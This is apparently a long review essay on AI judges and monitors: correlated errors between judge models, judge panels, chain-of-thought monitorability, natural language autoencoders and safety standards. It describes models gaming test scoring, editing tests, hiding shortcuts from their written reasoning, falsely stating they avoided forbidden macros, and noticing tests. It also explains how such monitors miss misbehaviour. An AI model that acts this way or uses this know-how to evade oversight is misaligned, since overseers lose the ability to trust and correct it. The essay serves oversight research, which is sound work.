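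Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers attract more mistakes than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of all mistakes and two others attract 15% each, two models that err independently will still choose the same wrong answer 54% of the time when both are wrong. Part of the overlap may therefore come from the questions, like the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Even so, someone relying on a judge model needs it to reject the wrong answers that the model it checks tends to give.

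Shared mistakes also distort the judges' marks. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% right against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers corrected for the models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves because they accept wrong answers they would also have given.

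Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a wider set of six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, since a wrong label counts every correct judge as wrong.

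Forecasts can be scored without relying on doubtful labels, because later events show which answer was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

### Reading activations instead of answers

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, may contain information missing from the answer. A judge that uses activations might therefore avoid some shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models assessed the same true and false claims from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, film reviews and questions about short texts.

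The researchers read each model in two ways. They asked it whether the claim was true, and they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a claim is true. Models tend to answer yes too readily, so the researchers adjusted the threshold for each model's answers until it accepted as many claims as its probe did. They then split the rate of false agreement into the two terms of their formula:

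| | Models' answers | Probes on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected by chance | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Additional overlap from correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False claims that both accepted | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The probes shared fewer errors almost entirely because they made fewer errors. The errors they did make were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers. The comparison also somewhat favours the probes, which were trained on labelled claims, while the models answered without such training.

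Another common precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family. With the same type of probe, this lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The benefit is so small because a lower correlation shrinks only the formula's second term, which accounts for about half of false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues checked this among the three families with several models each, where accuracy was similar within and across families. Pairing across families cut the second term from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while the first term rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer learns far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

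### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring the errors that a pair of models share normally requires labelled claims, but developers often use a judge because they have no labels. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial solution called the consistency floor. They give both models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error, and developers can detect it without knowing which claim is true.

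Suppose two models assess 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim. The test detects these 6, so the false-agreement rate is at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model is consistent, so neither the test nor any other analysis of the same answers can distinguish its answer from a correct one.

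The share of errors the test catches depends heavily on how the models answer. With the models' ordinary answers, the test caught 71 to 98% of shared errors, depending on the dataset, largely because the models said yes so often. After adjusting for this habit, it caught 30 to 78%, and with probes 5 to 77%. Training a model to be consistent removes the contradictions the test relies on, but not necessarily the errors. Finding few contradictions is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially for well-trained models. The test also needs properly matched claims, because a pair in which both are true would make two correct models look wrong.

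The floor gives a minimum number of shared errors but does not identify the ones that involve no contradiction. To find those, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the activations of both models to rank the claims both had accepted by how likely they were to be false. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was up to 0.82 on new claims from a familiar dataset but only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets it had not seen. For the simple facts, reviewing the top tenth of its ranking found 78% of the shared errors when the detector had trained on similar facts, and 38% when it had not. The detector sometimes did worse than guessing when applied to a dataset it had not trained on.

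A detector that read only the better single model did slightly better than one that read both. A simpler score ranks claims by how close the less confident probe was to rejecting them, and needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It reached 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe, beating the transferred detector, so it is a reasonable way to choose which of the claims the models agree on a person should review first. However, the experiment used fixed claims, and the models answered without reasoning first. A judge's errors might overlap more with another model's when it checks text that model wrote, but the experiment did not test this.

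### Panels of judges

Developers also combine several judges and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as

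k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. At this correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although identifying the best judge requires labelled examples. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between them to 0.456. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

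Ambiguity in the sentences, which the judges may have read differently from the public, doesn't explain most of the result. On the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones, and on a task with more definite answers they were worth 2.0.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why votes and averages can't remove this kind of error. Suppose each judge's score for an answer contains an error c that all judges share and an error u that is its own. If the errors are independent of one another, the average of J judges has an error variance of

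Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. Disagreement among the judges depends only on u, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. If every judge scores confident-sounding answers one point too high, the scores are the same as if those answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that identifying the shared error from the scores requires further assumptions or an outside measure of quality.

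The problem grows when a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because this favours answers that the judges overrate. If the errors of the average score have a variance of 1 and no unusually heavy tails, the expected overrating of the winner can be as high as about 1.2 points with two candidates and 2.6 with 32. Averaging still reduces the effect of the judges' individual errors. In a small test on maths problems, choosing by the average score of five judges instead of the score of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. More complex weightings did no better than a plain average.

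### A different judge or a more accurate one

A judge can be more independent because it is weaker. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and a group of small open models, which were right about 66% of the time. Putting their averages into the false-agreement formula gives a rough comparison of second judges for a leading model that errs in 8% of cases. The last row is hypothetical:

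| Second judge | Its error rate | Error correlation | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 6% |
| Small open model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 35% |
| Leading model with half the errors | 4% | 0.56 | 3.3% | 5% |

The small model would expose more of the first judge's errors than another leading model would. But it would disagree with the first judge in about a third of all cases and would itself be wrong in roughly seven out of eight of those, so using it is worthwhile only if someone can settle that many disputes. Halving the second judge's errors would work slightly better and cause far fewer disputes, provided that the correlation between the two judges' errors did not rise as accuracy improved. The studies of model similarity give some reason to think it would.

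In majority votes, a mixed panel of six leading and five small models did not consistently beat the three leading models. On the 400 cases, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time and the three leading models 93.3%. On a set of 300 safety-related cases, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the three leading models 68.0%.

A judge with a different design may still make some of the same mistakes as a language model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a cheaper kind of judge, and found that their errors were correlated too. Possible reasons include shared training data, overly literal reading and unstated marking conventions, but the data could not show which of these were responsible.

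### What a judge must be shown

An accurate, independent judge can still miss a mistake if it lacks the information that would reveal it. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a homeowner wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey onto their house. The first model retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

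The researchers then compared three judges on 1,100 claims, with and without showing them the document that was supposed to support each claim. A judge's score was the average of the share of unsupported claims it flagged and the share of supported claims it did not flag, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 57 to 59% without the document and 78 to 80% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document their scores differed by about two points at most.

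The judge can find most errors without the whole source. In one experiment, it found 91% of them when given only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. With the full text, it found 93% and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Giving it a source that belonged to a different question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer.

A correct reference answer, which many developers already have, can also mislead a judge. For news summaries, the judge scored 77% with the original article, 55% with a good human summary instead, and 62% with both. The judge treated accurate statements as errors when the reference summary left them out. But for questions with a single right answer, the reference answer worked better than the source.

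A poorly informed judge does more damage when a system acts on its criticism. In one test, models revised their responses to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, and a program counted how many requirements the responses met:

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None, before any revision | 84% |
| Judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| Judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
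| A bare request to revise | 87% |
| Exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

Acting on the first judge's reports fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that the responses had already met. This judge did not see the task at all, which is an unusually harsh condition. In a later run on a subset of the responses, a judge saw the user's request but not the specific requirements, and acting on its reports still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points. This setup resembles a real system in which the judge sees the user's message but not the developer's hidden instructions.

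Judges that saw the task did not always give useful feedback either. On arithmetic problems, criticism from one judge that saw the problem lowered the share of correct solutions from 88% to 86%, while criticism from a judge from another model family raised it. Kumar and colleagues also wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81, of which only 32 met the standard they had set. Their measurements are therefore a better reason to show judges the source than the theory of regulation from which they derived many of the predictions.

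Together, these experiments suggest giving a judge the relevant evidence before switching to a better judge or one from another company. The document raised accuracy by about 20 points, though this is not directly comparable with the one-point drop in false agreement from mixing model families. Even when the judge has the evidence, its accuracy and its overlap with the first model still matter, and a developer can measure both on a modest set of labelled cases.

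The two models also share a source. If the passage on building costs is ten years out of date, the judge will correctly find that it supports an answer repeating its figures, but the homeowner will still get the wrong price. To catch this error, the judge would need a current quotation from a builder, or at least a source that the first model had not used.

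## Models' own accounts of their reasoning

Besides source documents, developers can show a judge the other model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. This text may reveal a plan that the finished work does not. But the judge is then relying on text written by the model whose errors it is meant to catch.

A model's account of its reasoning can fail in two ways. It can omit what drove the action. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests instead of fixing the program, and mention only "tidying up" in its reasoning. An account can also be faithful but rest on a false assumption. An agent might write "this is the test copy, so I can delete it", act on that belief, and delete a company's customer database. A monitor that looks for bad intentions could pass both agents. More candid reasoning would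 expose the edited tests but would not prevent the deletion, because the second agent already stated the assumption it acted on.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at its actions and outputs. One measure of a monitor's effectiveness, used in *Monitoring monitorability*, multiplies the share of bad behaviour the monitor catches by the share of good behaviour it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

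The best-known evidence that models leave things out of their stated reasoning comes from experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025). The researchers put a hint towards a particular answer into the prompt and checked whether the model's answer followed it. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) summarize the result in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, models acted on hints that they never mentioned in their reasoning. In related work, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The answer often stayed the same, so in those cases it had not depended on those steps.

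These experiments work because the researchers know what they changed, whereas in ordinary use nobody knows which influence to look for. The experiments also need repeated runs, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026).

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called chain-of-thought monitoring imperfect and possibly fragile, but recommended that developers invest in it. The newest measurements support that warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

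One of these properties is how much a model needs to write down. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, maths problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, its text must contain some of them. If it can solve the problem without writing, a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence that nothing suspicious happened.

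AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they leave things out in normal use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the same two abilities. Models that predict text better, and some with changed architectures, reason better without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. *Astra is hard to monitor* provides direct evidence for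 this by quoting OpenAI's own documentation, which reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google accidentally made omissions more common in a model's written reasoning. It was penalizing the model for gaming the scoring of tasks instead of doing them, and the penalty also applied to the reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

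Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have seen the 61% drop and concluded that the penalty was working. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as much as the signs of them did, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the ones the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end.

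This was a small run that did not contribute to any product, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models. But Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

A penalty for shortcuts can train a model to leave them out of its reasoning. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points more than honest work, and a grader subtracts 20 points whenever it detects one. The grader reads the reasoning, so it detects 90% of the shortcuts mentioned there but only 20% of the others. On average, a shortcut then earns 8 points less than honest work if the reasoning mentions it and 6 points more if it doesn't.

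| What the model does | Extra points | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 10 | 18 | −8 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 10 | 4 | +6 |

Training reinforces whatever scores highest, which here is the unmentioned shortcut. If the grader looked only at the solution and detected 20% of all shortcuts, a shortcut would score +6 whether or not the reasoning mentioned it. Training would still encourage shortcuts, but it would not reward leaving them out of the reasoning. A separate monitor could then find them there, and the developers could fix the task.

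Hiding the reasoning from the grader is not complete protection, however. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) argues that training can favour motivated reasoning even if the reward never evaluates the reasoning directly. For instance, if breaking a rule increases the reward, training may reinforce whatever reasoning leads to breaking it, such as an argument that the rule does not apply in this case. The argument might then appear faithfully in the chain of thought, and a monitor that rated it plausible would allow the action.

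### Turning activations into English

A model's activations may contain information missing from its written reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method for translating activations into English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation h from one layer of the network and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

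The training signal is the squared distance between the two:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns to reduce this error by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. Training doesn't require correct descriptions of the activations, which are generally unknown.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

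FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation).

Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The trained NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The error does not depend on whether the description is readable or true. To get readable English, the researchers first have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize the text leading up to each activation, and train both copies on those summaries. During later training, they also penalize the verbalizer for drifting from its initial writing style.

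The method has helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the answer began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

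NLAs also produced evidence of reasoning that models had not written down. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, a type of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but nothing in the model's written output did. In a safety test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, it declined and never mentioned that the scenario might be a test, but the NLA produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

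But NLAs also make things up. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the passage did not mention. False claims about the text were common, and training did not make them rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring across neighbouring words were more often true. They therefore recommend reading NLA descriptions for themes and treating them as hypotheses to test by other methods. Claims about the text can easily be checked against it, but there is no comparable check for claims about what the model was thinking.

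Each NLA is also limited to examining one layer. The verbalizer is a language model, so its descriptions can include inferences that go beyond what the activation contains. No one can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that successful reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to recover the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. Where the wording of such a claim does affect the score, it does so by changing how closely the reconstruction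 matches the activation, whether or not the claim is true.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor also start as copies of the same model and are trained together. If the verbalizer consistently uses a misleading phrase for some activation, the reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for and still recover the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers validate the NLAs they release with the same quantity they used to train them.

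*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. This was in an artificial setting where researchers knew the true content of every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which makes codes that depend on exact wording unlikely. The result doesn't rule out false claims, though, because a false claim normally survives paraphrase and translation.

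In another experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started some NLAs with implausible descriptions, such as one about dogs for a baking recipe. If rewarding reconstruction favored true descriptions, training should have corrected these. But their plausibility rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%, while the plausibility of descriptions from NLAs with a plausible start fell from 21% to 7.6%. Whether a description is true may therefore depend more on the initial summaries than on the training signal.

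Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on both reconstruction and other evidence, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge. How well the other evidence answers the objection depends on the case.

They deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This is weak evidence, because the results were noisy and concerned only claims about the text. Deleting false claims related to the text also hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this if the score rewarded closeness to the activation and true claims merely tended to be closer.

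The strongest evidence comes from changing the activations. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that it described a penalty for even numbers, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change to the activations. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited state could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about the reward. That is possible, but an auditor mainly needs to know whether the information about rewards influenced the answer, and the test is evidence that it did.

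A similar edit, which changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time. Such tests can therefore support a description without showing that it is complete.

Their objection is harder to answer for a model's awareness of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with ordinary use, made test prompts more realistic, and altered activations to increase or decrease awareness. Each time, the NLA's references to testing changed as predicted, even where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. Something in the activations clearly tracks the difference, but a state that only registered artificial wording or a benchmark's format would change in the same way. For a safety team, a model that notices odd wording is very different from one that behaves well because it expects to be watched.

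Šekrst and Geld propose listing claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does, and marking the latter as hypotheses until someone tests them by changing the activation. They also want developers to publish how often an NLA's checkable claims are false. This seems a reasonable requirement for using NLAs in an audit. It would not solve the problem of hidden aims in a real model, where nobody has an independent record of what the model was trying to do.

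### Do written reasons help readers find mistakes?

Even a perfect NLA would only make omissions easier to find. In another of the case studies, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA, the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal computation supported this. The same explanation would have been just as faithful if the tool had been right and the model's arithmetic wrong, so someone still has to do the sum to know which number to trust.

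*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasons help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, using a measure called error verifiability. The paper sorts answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without the reasons. The score is the average, across the four groups, of how often readers who see the reasons judge correctly. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer judges 90% of them correctly. The same reader scores 50% on error verifiability, because they get 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the two groups of wrong ones.

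In a small study, 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths test judged answers to competition-style problems. Language models judged the same answers, either at once or after some reasoning of their own:

| Who judged the answers | Correct without the written reasons | Correct with them |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Language models, judging at once | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Language models, reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

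Each student judged eight answers with reasons and eight without, so the students' figures correspond to 123 correct judgements out of 152 with reasons and 127 out of 152 without. The difference is far too small to establish that the reasons did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. The models that judged immediately gained a great deal from the reasons, though about as much as they gained from working on the problem themselves.

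Zhu and colleagues used language models as readers for the rest of their experiments, because the models' judgements, when shown the reasons, agreed moderately well with the students'. They followed two small models through the stages of training. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points on school arithmetic, but error verifiability barely changed. One stage, which trains a model towards the responses people prefer, made errors harder to spot. Of the wrong answers from one model that readers had accepted without reasons, they caught 72% with the reasons before this stage and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made the reasons for wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing.

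In a comparison of seven models, the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest error verifiability, mainly because readers missed more of their wrong answers. This may be partly because strong models fail only on hard questions, where mistakes are difficult for anyone to see. The measure accounts for difficulty only by separating answers that readers judged correctly without seeing the reasons from those they misjudged. Either way, someone who checks a strong model's work by reading its reasons will catch a smaller share of its mistakes than its accuracy might suggest.

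Two methods that added information helped readers. Rewriting the reasons in a different style, or in wording that better reflected the model's confidence, did not. For maths, Zhu and colleagues compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the reasons to bring out any inconsistencies. This can't expose a mistake that occurs in every attempt. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check. The equivalent for the agent that deleted the customer database would be to look up which database it was connected to before letting it proceed.

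## Finding what is shared and checking it against the world

Looking up which database an agent is connected to is an outside check, because the connection settings don't depend on what the agent wrote. Designers can search for such checks systematically. They list everything the safeguard depends on, including sensors, code, the model of the environment, any encoder, training data, labels, a base model, assumptions and people. They do the same for its explanation and mark what appears on both lists. For each marked item, they ask what people would see if it were wrong.

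### A dependence table for a ward alarm

A hypothetical alarm on a 30-bed hospital ward warns nurses when a patient is becoming dangerously ill. It takes the patient's oxygen level and pulse from a finger clip, and the breathing rate from the nurses' notes. Its model was trained on another hospital's records to predict which patients would move to intensive care. A tablet shows the risk score, the readings that contributed most to it, and a one-sentence explanation that a language model writes from those readings.

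| Item | Alarm uses it | Explanation uses it | What staff would see if it were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger clip | Yes | Yes | A gap if the clip falls off, but a normal oxygen level if it reads too high |
| Breathing rate in the notes | Yes | Yes | A plausible number, even if the nurse guessed it |
| Software that collects the readings | Yes | Yes | An old reading that looks current, unless the tablet shows its time |
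| Assumption that patients breathe ordinary air | Yes | Yes | A normal oxygen level in a patient who depends on an oxygen mask |
| Training records from another hospital | Yes | Yes, through the model | Sensible reasons for a wrong score |
| Label "moved to intensive care" | Yes | Yes, through the model | A low score for patients who tend to get worse without getting a bed there |
| Language model | No | Yes | A sentence that contradicts the readings beside it |

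The language model should worry the ward least, since its mistakes don't affect the alarm and a nurse can spot many of them. A clip that falls off affects both the alarm and the explanation, but everyone can see the gap it leaves. The dangerous errors affect both and leave nothing odd on the tablet. People can be a shared item too, since the nurse who guessed the breathing rate may also read the explanation.

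Suppose the ward can add only one more check. A second finger clip would catch a broken clip, but if this type of clip reads too high for some patients, both clips will do so. A blood sample gives a better oxygen measurement, but only for one moment. A chest band that counts breaths would cover more rows of the table. Patients in trouble often breathe faster, and the band would register this whether the clip read too high, the nurse had guessed the breathing rate, or a mask was keeping the oxygen level up. The ward chooses the band and gives it its own alert. Feeding its readings into the model might make the alarm more accurate, but the band would then become another shared item.

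The band does not address the training records or the label, which only the patients' later histories can test. The table also omits anything its makers failed to think of, so someone outside the design team should read it too. *R-BED* (2026) takes a related approach to evidence about AI systems, grading it on four levels of independence.

### What safety standards require

Safety engineers already do much of this for machines. The software part of IEC 61508, as Ashmore and colleagues quote it, requires a "suitable common cause failure analysis" and defences against any credible mechanism it finds. Rausand and Lundteigen list properties that can expose several devices to one cause, such as shared software, procedures, maintenance staff or location. The standard's checklist for estimating β has 37 questions, of which 20 concern physical design and 10 concern people and procedures. That balance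 may be wrong for some industries. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) compared the standard's defences with historical railway data and found that operational factors were the main contributors to common-cause failures.

IEC 61508 uses the term common-cause failure only for separate channels that fail together. An explanation is not normally a channel, because it cannot stop the machine or start the treatment by itself. A team could therefore follow the standard carefully and never ask what the explanation shares with the safeguard. This gap would be serious if the team also relied on readers of the explanation to catch the safeguard's mistakes.

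*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO 26262, the main standard for cars, as covering hardware faults and systematic faults. The standard calls for an analysis of dependent failures, which include common-cause failures and cascading failures, where one part's failure causes another's. Engineers who want to split a strict safety requirement between two less strictly developed parts must first show that the parts are sufficiently independent. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that are inadequate even though nothing has broken. It would cover the warehouse robot's collision on the wet floor if the robot were a car.

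The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.152, also quoted by Ashmore and colleagues, warns that one software design error could disable redundant safety channels, and that "some form of diversity may be necessary" in addition to quality assurance. One form is to trigger protection from different physical quantities. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that nuclear plants commonly use temperature, pressure and flow in this way.

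The aviation software standard DO-178C is more cautious about diversity, and treats dissimilar software as extra protection on top of its other requirements. This is because developers usually cannot measure how dissimilar two programs are, and work done before the programs diverge, such as writing the requirements, can put the same error in both. The ward's table has the same limitation, because it can list what two checks share but cannot measure the effect.

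Standards for AI mainly add guidance on training data and on what happens after release. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), warns that a learned model will be incorrect if its training data omit important cases, and that training it on more of the common cases can steer it away from rare but real ones. Its suggested measures include diversity and a supervising function that keeps the AI within safe limits. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends the car standards with chapters on collecting data from vehicles in use, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and reapproving retrained models.

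Standards bodies are preparing firmer rules. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute, describes a planned specification with requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a part with worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026. In June, ISO (2026) published guidance on risk management for medical devices that use machine learning, but it does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. The ward alarm's risk model would fit the guidance, but the language model that writes its explanations would probably put the whole device outside it.

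### Testing whether the model still fits

A safety proof covers only a model of the machine. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive tests from the model to check, while the machine is running, whether the proof still applies to it.

Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the amount of water in the tank, m the maximum, and f the net flow into the tank, which is at most 1 litre per second in either direction. A controller sets the flow at least once every ε seconds. In the model, the water changes at exactly the rate f, and the controller may only choose flows that satisfy

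−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

At the upper limit, the tank would be exactly full after ε seconds, when the controller chooses again. This is enough to prove that the amount of water in the model always stays between 0 and m.

In a real tank, a valve may stick or a pipe may leak. An alarm that goes off when x exceeds m would come too late, because the tank would already have overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer instead check whether the model has at least one possible run that leads from the previous measurement to the current one. In its original form, this question involves loops and differential equations, which a computer cannot easily evaluate while the machine is running. A theorem prover therefore converts it in advance into plain arithmetic, along with a proof that any pair of measurements that passes the arithmetic test fits the model. For the tank, the main condition is

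new amount = old amount + flow × elapsed time,

where the elapsed time must not exceed ε. In practice the test also needs some slack for effects the model neglects.

The method produces three monitors. Suppose the tank holds at most 10 litres, contains 9, and has a controller that runs every 2 seconds:

- The controller monitor checks a command before it takes effect. The limit is (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5 litres per second, so if the controller chooses 0.8, the monitor substitutes a fallback action that the engineers have proved safe.
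- The model monitor checks what happened. After 2 seconds at 0.4 litres per second, the tank should contain 9.8 litres. If the gauge reads 9.95 and the slack is 0.05, water is getting in that the model does not account for, and the fallback takes over.
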